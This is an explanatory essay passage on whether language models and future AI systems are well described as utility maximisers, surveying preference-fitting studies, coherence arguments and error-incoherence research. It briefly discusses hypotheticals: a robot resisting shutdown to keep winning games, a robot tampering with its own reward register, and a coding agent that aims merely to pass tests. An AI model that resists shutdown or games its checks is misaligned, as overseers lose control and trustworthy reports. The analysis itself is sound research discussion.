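A utility-maximiser model needs beliefs as well as utilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested beliefs separately from utilities, largely by telling models what to aim for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

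Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. In one prompt, they might tell the model to order a kidney test if the chance of disease is above 1/3. In another, they might say that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, and in a third, they might offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser would say yes to each of the three in exactly the cases where the probability of disease is above 1/3.

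They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions the formula is

log odds of yes = a + b × log(z / (1 − z)), with b above zero.

Each question has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single real number could encode any pattern of answers, much as an unrestricted utility function can fit any behaviour.

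Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b on one set of cases. Then, in new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The predictions for the best models also stayed accurate when the decisions used a wording or domain not used in the fitting, which is a harder test than predicting more choices from the same kind of menu. For these models, a forecaster may not need 16 questions, because just asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models often treated equivalent questions differently, for example by accepting a bet only at a higher probability.

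These results support part of the utility-maximiser model. They show that the best models act on fairly consistent beliefs when a prompt supplies the goal or the payoffs, but they don't show what a model will aim for when nobody gives it a goal.

The belief also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model followed. Probabilities from one conversation still helped to predict decisions in another, but those from the same conversation as the decision generally helped more.

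### Fitting preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied what language models aim for when several goals conflict. Three models played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In a public goods game, players could give tokens to a shared project. In a collective-risk game, giving too little could cause a loss for both players. In a resource game, taking too much could exhaust a shared stock. Each choice also had a stated effect on the environment.

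Abels and colleagues described the models' preferences, up to a change of scale, with

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × (gap between payoffs) + v × environment.

The weight a measures altruism. It is 0 for a player that considers only its own payoff, 1/2 for one that counts both payoffs equally, and 1 for one that considers only its partner's.

They first estimated these weights from 15 economic choice tasks, most of them established tests for people. For all three models, the estimate of *a* was close to 1/2 and the weight on the environment was substantial. In the games, the same models behaved as though *a* were close to 0, and usually as though the weight on the environment were lower too.

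The difference can change the predicted choice. Suppose giving away one token returns 0.5 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. With a = 1/2, and ignoring inequality and the environment, giving the token changes the bracketed sum by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.15, so the player should give it. With a = 0, the change is −0.5, so the player should keep it. In the final round of the games, the models earned more than the weights from the choice tasks predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

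Abels and colleagues then used the models' choices in the games to fit preferences and errors together. Their fit allows for noisy choices, discounting of later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and occasional random slips. They also gave the models personas with known priorities, such as caring only about the environment. This let them compare several ways of predicting choices in scenarios left out of the fitting.

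Estimating a language model's preferences and errors together generally predicted its behaviour best. This joint fit beat forecasts based on the priorities in the model's instructions, whether those forecasts assumed optimal choices or fitted the errors. It also beat a fit that estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect choices. Estimating the preferences and estimating the errors therefore both improve the forecast.

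Parameters fitted to one game also predicted choices in other games, usually at least as accurately as someone who knew the persona's instructions and assumed optimal play. This is encouraging after the failure of the choice tasks, but the games were similar. They used the same kinds of payoff, lasted at most five rounds, and specified exactly how the model's partner would behave.

The fitted weights varied between games even when the instructions were explicit. For personas told to care only about the environment, the average weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

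Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove that its division between preferences and errors is the only possible one. It relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann called normative assumptions, including a starting presumption that players look ahead and mostly choose what they value.

### Knowing where the wall is

A language model may have the relevant information and still not act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. At each step it could go left, right, up or down.

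Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each possible next state. When they forced the model to act before reasoning, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of its actions in the test data, compared with 45.2% after reasoning. Guessing uniformly among four moves would get 25%.

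This accuracy is far below that of the fits to menus, even though there are only four actions. The method predicted an optimal planner's moves considerably better, so the poor result is probably due to the language model's behaviour as well as the method.

The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model took, both calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. It fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards. The probes recovered the model's position less accurately after reasoning than before, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the fall. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. But part of the measured gap may come from errors in the fitted values, because they predicted fewer than half of the model's actions.

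Okcu and colleagues got a better forecast by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose at once. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through, and in the last quarter of the reasoning the model gave an average probability of 92% to the action it eventually took. Someone who can interrupt a model this way may not need a utility function to predict its next action.

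However, a single added sentence can make the forecast wrong. When the researchers added one asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A utility function fitted to undisturbed reasoning would not predict these switches.

### Whose preferences are they?

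The discussion so far mostly covers models answering in their usual manner, but a prompt can make the same model play a different character, or *persona*, with different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to choices between tasks under several personas. The utilities of an evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so knowing the assistant's preferences would barely help predict what the evil persona would choose.

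Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict the default assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they applied the same probe to the internal activity of the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's own utilities at 0.24. This is weak, but better than assuming that the evil persona has the same utilities as the assistant.

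The pattern that the probe had found also affected choices. When the researchers strengthened it in the text of one task and weakened it in the text of the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the change, it chose that task about 1% of the time. The same method worked under the other personas they tested, so the personas seem to share some of the mechanism for choosing, even though they choose different things.

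Gilg and colleagues looked for a single underlying set of preferences that would predict a language model's choices whatever persona it adopted, and found no clear evidence of one. Someone who wants to predict a model's choices in a particular product should therefore measure its preferences under that product's prompt.

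## Whether more capable AI systems are better described as utility maximisers

Language models fit utility functions well on menus and less well in open-ended work. One way to guess whether later systems will fit better is to extend the trends. Some writers on AI risk have instead offered an argument meant to cover capable systems of any design. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system whose choices are inconsistent wastes resources that it could have used for its goals.
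2. As systems become more capable, training, selection or self-correction removes this waste.
3. If a system avoids such waste, some utility function represents its choices.
4. That function is fairly simple and concerns outcomes in the world.
5. A utility-maximiser model will therefore predict what advanced AI systems do.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems of any design would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that traders and competing species push each other towards consistency by exploiting each other's inconsistencies, but that this puts pressure only on the weaknesses being exploited at the time. He expected that an AI system able to rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.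 He also gave the example of a robot that values winning chess games, which will resist being switched off because it can't win any games afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more cautious claim than Omohundro's in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. Perfect consistency takes more computation than any real system has. But if a person can predict that a more capable system will have an inconsistency that sets back its goals, the system can presumably find it too and remove it with little effort. So we shouldn't expect to predict an advanced system's specific inconsistencies. This claim is easier to defend but less useful for forecasting, because someone who can't predict a system's mistakes may not be able to predict its successes either.

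### Who removes the waste?

Inconsistent choices can waste resources even if nobody exploits them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, moving the money would save more lives. If no reallocation would save more lives, the administrator's decisions fit some price per life, apart from complications with projects too big for the budget.

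In this example, we can say that the administrator wasted money only because we know what the money was meant to achieve. The price per life may also fail to predict some choices. An administrator who has accepted every project below $500,000 per life and rejected every project above $600,000 might accept or reject one at $550,000.

It is less clear that anything will remove all the waste. Suppose a company's three directors rank three sites for a new factory. One prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many successful companies decide by vote anyway, presumably because nobody can exploit this cycle or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

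To exploit the preference cycle, someone would have to know about it, control the options and want to take advantage of it. Such a person could often cheat the board more easily by giving it false information, which consistent preferences wouldn't prevent. Checking for consistency also takes computation that a system could use to learn more about factories. With 60 optional projects, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations to compare.

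A system that corrects its own inconsistent preferences may also create a successor that acts against its present ones. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. To build a consistent successor, it has to drop one of these preferences. If it drops the last, the successor may pay to swap a cherry for an apple, which the present system considers worse. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, notes that a theorem about exploitable systems doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a utility maximiser.

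The best reply is a narrower claim, that a capable system should look more consistent in the situations it often meets. Developers and the systems themselves will probably remove waste that is frequent, visible and easy to fix. The evidence from menus fits this fairly well. Preference cycles become rarer as language models become more capable, but some models still have a strong bias towards whichever option comes first, perhaps because that bias rarely causes problems in ordinary use.

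### Preferences with gaps

Even a system that wastes nothing may not fit a utility function. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require a chooser, for any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a chooser may do neither. Suppose someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function fits, because the album can't have the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

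An observer who defines preferences by single choices will miss this gap, since the person has to take something. But we can test for a gap in a system we can start afresh many times. Suppose a language model picks the egg with a dollar over the egg alone 99% of the time, and picks the album over the egg alone half the time. According to the noisy-choice rule, adding the dollar multiplies the odds against the album by 99, so the model should pick the album over the egg with a dollar only 1% of the time. If it still picks the album half the time, the rule is wrong and a gap is a better description.

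Thornley suggests a policy that keeps a system with gaps from being exploited: the system never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. The policy has them refuse the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar they gave up. They never have to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades and plan for them.

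Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that a system must either maximise expected utility or risk doing worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses, and other theorems that do either concern only beliefs or assume complete preferences. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness and the other three axioms, but its arguments for those three assume completeness.

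A critic replying below the post offered a small counterexample. If a system puts a price on every possible swap between situations, and no sequence of swaps can take its money and return it to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. This is a theorem about avoiding losses, but, as Thornley replied, it rules out only cycles, and a utility function requires more than that. It also assumes that the system has a price for every swap, which a system with a preferential gap doesn't.

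In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen extends the defence of preference gaps. Under his rule, a system considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that it did not earlier consider worse than another of those plans. He proves that a system following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

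A system with incomplete preferences might still come to act as though they were complete. Petersen compares such a system to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but not before. For systems that don't know which choices lie ahead, he proves that the gaps in their preferences don't close if no new options appear, and that some gaps always remain if new options do appear. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objects that the paper's choice rule just moves the whole process to the first step.

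For prediction, both sides seem partly right. A utility function fitted to the mule's first few steps will predict the rest of its walk, but it will fail on the next mule. Similarly, one fitted to an earlier conversation with a language model will fail on a new conversation with the same model. In both new cases, the choice has not yet been made.

None of this shows that training will produce preference gaps. A defender of the original argument can reply that a system with complete preferences is simpler, since it doesn't have to remember which options it turned down, and that training may favour the simpler system. But developers might create gaps on purpose. Thornley has proposed them as part of a design for systems that are willing to shut down when someone presses a button.

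### Markets and committees

Financial markets are hard to exploit but have no utility function of their own. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes looking for one. Because it is extremely hard to make money from an efficient market, he expected the usual arguments to imply that the market as a whole maximises something. He then found an economics result showing that even ideal markets need not maximise anything.

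A market's choices depend on how it reached its present position. Wentworth imagines a group of traders who together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The price at which they will then exchange the two depends on which traders became rich in the meantime.

Suppose there are only two traders. Ann always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple and 20% in Google, while Bob does the reverse. When they hold 150 shares of each company between them, the price of an Apple share, measured in Google shares, is

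(0.2 + 0.6w) / (0.8 − 0.6w),

where w is Ann's share of their wealth. If she has half, the price is 1. If she has two thirds, it is 1.5. Offered 1.2 Google shares for an Apple share, the pair should sell in one case and refuse in the other, although their total holdings are the same. No utility function of those totals can predict both answers. Suppose they started with equal wealth and 100 shares of each company. Then both positions are better for both traders than the start, so neither trader had to accept a loss on the way.

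Even if a modeller includes the distribution of wealth in the description of each outcome, Ann prefers the outcome where she is richer and Bob prefers the other. A market that moves only when both agree therefore has no preference between the two outcomes. The group has a preferential gap even though each member has a utility function.

The same might be true of an AI system with several competing goals, which we can treat as a committee whose members each have a veto. Such a committee can still miss opportunities. Suppose it has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it judges each trade separately, one member vetoes the first and the committee never gets the dollar. A committee that plans ahead can accept both trades.

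A capable committee can also bargain, which is the best reply to the market example. If its members agree at the outset on fixed weights for their goals, the committee can maximise the weighted sum, which is a utility function. Members who share beliefs can usually gain from such an agreement if they can enforce it. A forecaster would then need to know the weights, and whether the members keep to the agreement after one of them becomes more powerful. Wentworth instead thinks that markets show something is wrong with the current mathematics of ideal agents, though he still sees an ideal agent as a limiting case that real systems approach.

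### From consistency to goals

Every behaviour fits some utility function, so even if every advanced system fitted one, we would still need to know what kind. Shah makes this objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, and Ngo makes it too. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the objection is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

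Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This could happen in a system that already has some weak or conflicting preferences about the world. For example, a cleaning robot might carry a box from the hall to the kitchen in the morning and back again in the afternoon. If its developers remove such waste, it will have more time to clean. Removing inconsistencies therefore helps a system pursue a goal it already has, but this is much weaker evidence that a system without goals would acquire one. A later AI Impacts page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also states that consistency doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

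A stronger case for simple goals comes from how developers train AI systems. A company that pays for a coding agent wants working software and will reward changes that produce it. But this argument needs evidence about which goals training instils, and these may differ from what the developer wanted. CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to head for the end even when the coin was elsewhere. The theorems about keeping options open don't provide the missing evidence, because they also assume rewards that depend on states of the world.

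Systems that all maximise a simple function of outcomes can behave very differently, as Omohundro's chess robot shows. Suppose the robot stores the number of games it has won in a register. If its utility function concerns the games, it will keep playing. If the function concerns the register, the robot may stop playing and increase the stored number instead. The two functions give the same predictions until the robot finds out how to change the register. If the function concerns only winning the current game, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off when that game is over.

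### When errors point in different directions

If the coherence argument is right, then as systems become more capable, their mistakes will look more like the steady pursuit of some goal, even if it is the wrong one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the opposite idea, the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent systems behave less consistently and that no single goal describes them well.

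They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers vary between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors average to zero.

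The table shows the squared-error version of this measure for invented models answering a question with four options. Hägele and colleagues used this version and two others.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise a random wrong option | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
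| Right 60% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The last model scores 0.90 although all its mistakes are identical. High error-incoherence therefore means that a model doesn't fail reliably, but its failures can still have something in common.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, which share one design and range up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about how an AI should behave. For the software repairs, the researchers represented each attempt as a list of which unit tests the model's code passed or failed.

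Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence in every comparison. Models' errors varied more on questions they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers then compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. The same held for software repairs that took more actions than usual. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the incoherence.

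Telling models to reason for longer improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. This may be because models with a larger reasoning budget go back and correct their mistakes more often.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. When the researchers sorted science questions by reasoning length, models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence.

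Size had its clearest effect in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This is weak evidence, because people may know more about the varied lives of famous humans than about those of ants.

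### What the hot mess leaves open

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results count against predicting that a model has one wrong goal and will fail the same way every time. But they measured bias only relative to the correct answer. A coding agent that always wants to finish quickly might fail different tests on each attempt, so its error would be mostly variance even though one goal explains every attempt.

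The tasks also had clear targets, which the researchers think matched what developers wanted the models to do. They warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train a system towards a badly specified objective. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be such a case, since hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction, though they were also influencing one another. The language models in the study all date from 2025 and are much less capable than current ones.

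Their theoretical explanation is that only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems act as optimisers, so it should take a lot of effort to turn a language model into one. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions, because training doesn't pick a system at random.

The results are compatible with preferences becoming more coherent in menu choices as models become more capable. Choosing from a menu is a single step, while mistakes can accumulate over a long task. If a model takes the right step 98% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Under the same conditions, a better model that is right 99.5% of the time completes a 200-step task only 37% of the time. If users give better models longer tasks, the models' individual choices can therefore become more reliable without their work on whole tasks becoming more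 predictable.

Error-incoherence is also a share of the error, so a model can become more consistent in absolute terms while a growing share of its remaining error is inconsistent. For example, the last two models in the table have scores of 0.60 and 0.90, but the second has less than half the variance of the first. And menu experiments often average repeated choices before fitting utilities, which removes much of the variation that the hot-mess study measures.

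Averaging also helped when Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the fourth model in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to about 0.04. A utility function may therefore predict the result of a vote among many attempts better than it predicts any single attempt. Such voting is often impossible when actions affect the world, because nobody can restore the earlier state for another try.

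### Abilities, maps and useless keys

Another way to assess a model is to measure how well its actions serve an assigned goal, given what it knows and can do, as Everitt and colleagues did with their block-stacking task. Arghal and colleagues report that this work also found this kind of goal-directedness to be distinct from performance and to generalise across tasks. So a more capable model may get better results without using its abilities more fully. But measuring how fully a model uses its abilities on one task gives a forecaster some basis for predicting how fully it will use them on another.

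Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids it could see completely. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but its accuracy fell to 66.6% in mazes with only one route between any two points. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Modelling the agent as a goal-seeker therefore predicts its moves well on simple grids and less well as planning gets harder.

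Some of the agent's errors may come from mistaken beliefs. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the internal map the researchers recovered with probes. This is suggestive, but many squares have more than one good move, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed map did (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers think this is partly because they had to pick one location each for the agent and the goal, when the internal map was vague about both. Changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't reliably change the agent's moves, so it isn't clear that the agent used what the probes found.

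The probes found only short plans. Before the agent reasoned, the best probe recovered the agent's next five moves 7.3% of the time. That is far better than the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing, but much too low to forecast a route.

In the most useful experiment for choosing between models of behaviour, an agent reached the goal every time when it needed a key to open a door. The researchers then removed the door, so the key did nothing. The agent still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

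The stated goal still predicted 97.2% of moves in the version without a door. But it couldn't predict which of two equally short routes the agent would take, or where the agent would go when it made a mistake. To predict those moves, a forecaster needs to know that keys usually matter in games, which the agent had probably learned from its training text.

### Choosing a first guess

For a new AI system, these results suggest starting with a utility-maximiser model when the task has a clear measure of success and the developers trained the system on that measure in many different settings. A coding agent whose work must pass automatic tests is a good candidate. Its likely goal is "pass the tests", which may differ from "write good software". The model should work better if the agent can run the tests itself and correct its mistakes, because errors then don't accumulate.

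The model is also more useful when the forecaster can list the actions that make a real difference and one of them is clearly better than the rest. When several actions are nearly as good as the best one, knowing the goal does little to help predict which the system will choose, and habits like going towards a key may decide between them.

A model of habits is a better first guess when the developers trained the system mainly to imitate examples, or when the new task merely resembles a familiar one. The two kinds of model can also be used together, as with the bacterium *E. coli*, which Wentworth discusses in the AXRP interview. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing, and otherwise stops, tumbles and swims off in a random direction. "It wants sugar" predicts that bacteria will gather around a sugar cube, while the swimming rule predicts when each one will tumble. To tell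 a goal from a habit, a forecaster can remove the usual reason for an action, as the researchers did with the door, and see whether the action continues.

A model of roles is more suitable when the prompt tells the system who it is or when a scene resembles a familiar kind of story. The forecaster should then fit preferences separately for each role.

When developers have rewarded a system for several things that can conflict, such as being helpful, cautious and quick, it may be better to model it as having several competing goals. One sign of this is that fresh copies of the system choose differently between the same options, and a small improvement to one option doesn't change how often they choose it. Another is that the system's choices depend on which goal its recent choices have favoured. Within a single run, the forecaster can watch the first few choices and then use a utility function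 to predict the rest. For a new run, it is safer to forecast how often the system will take each option.
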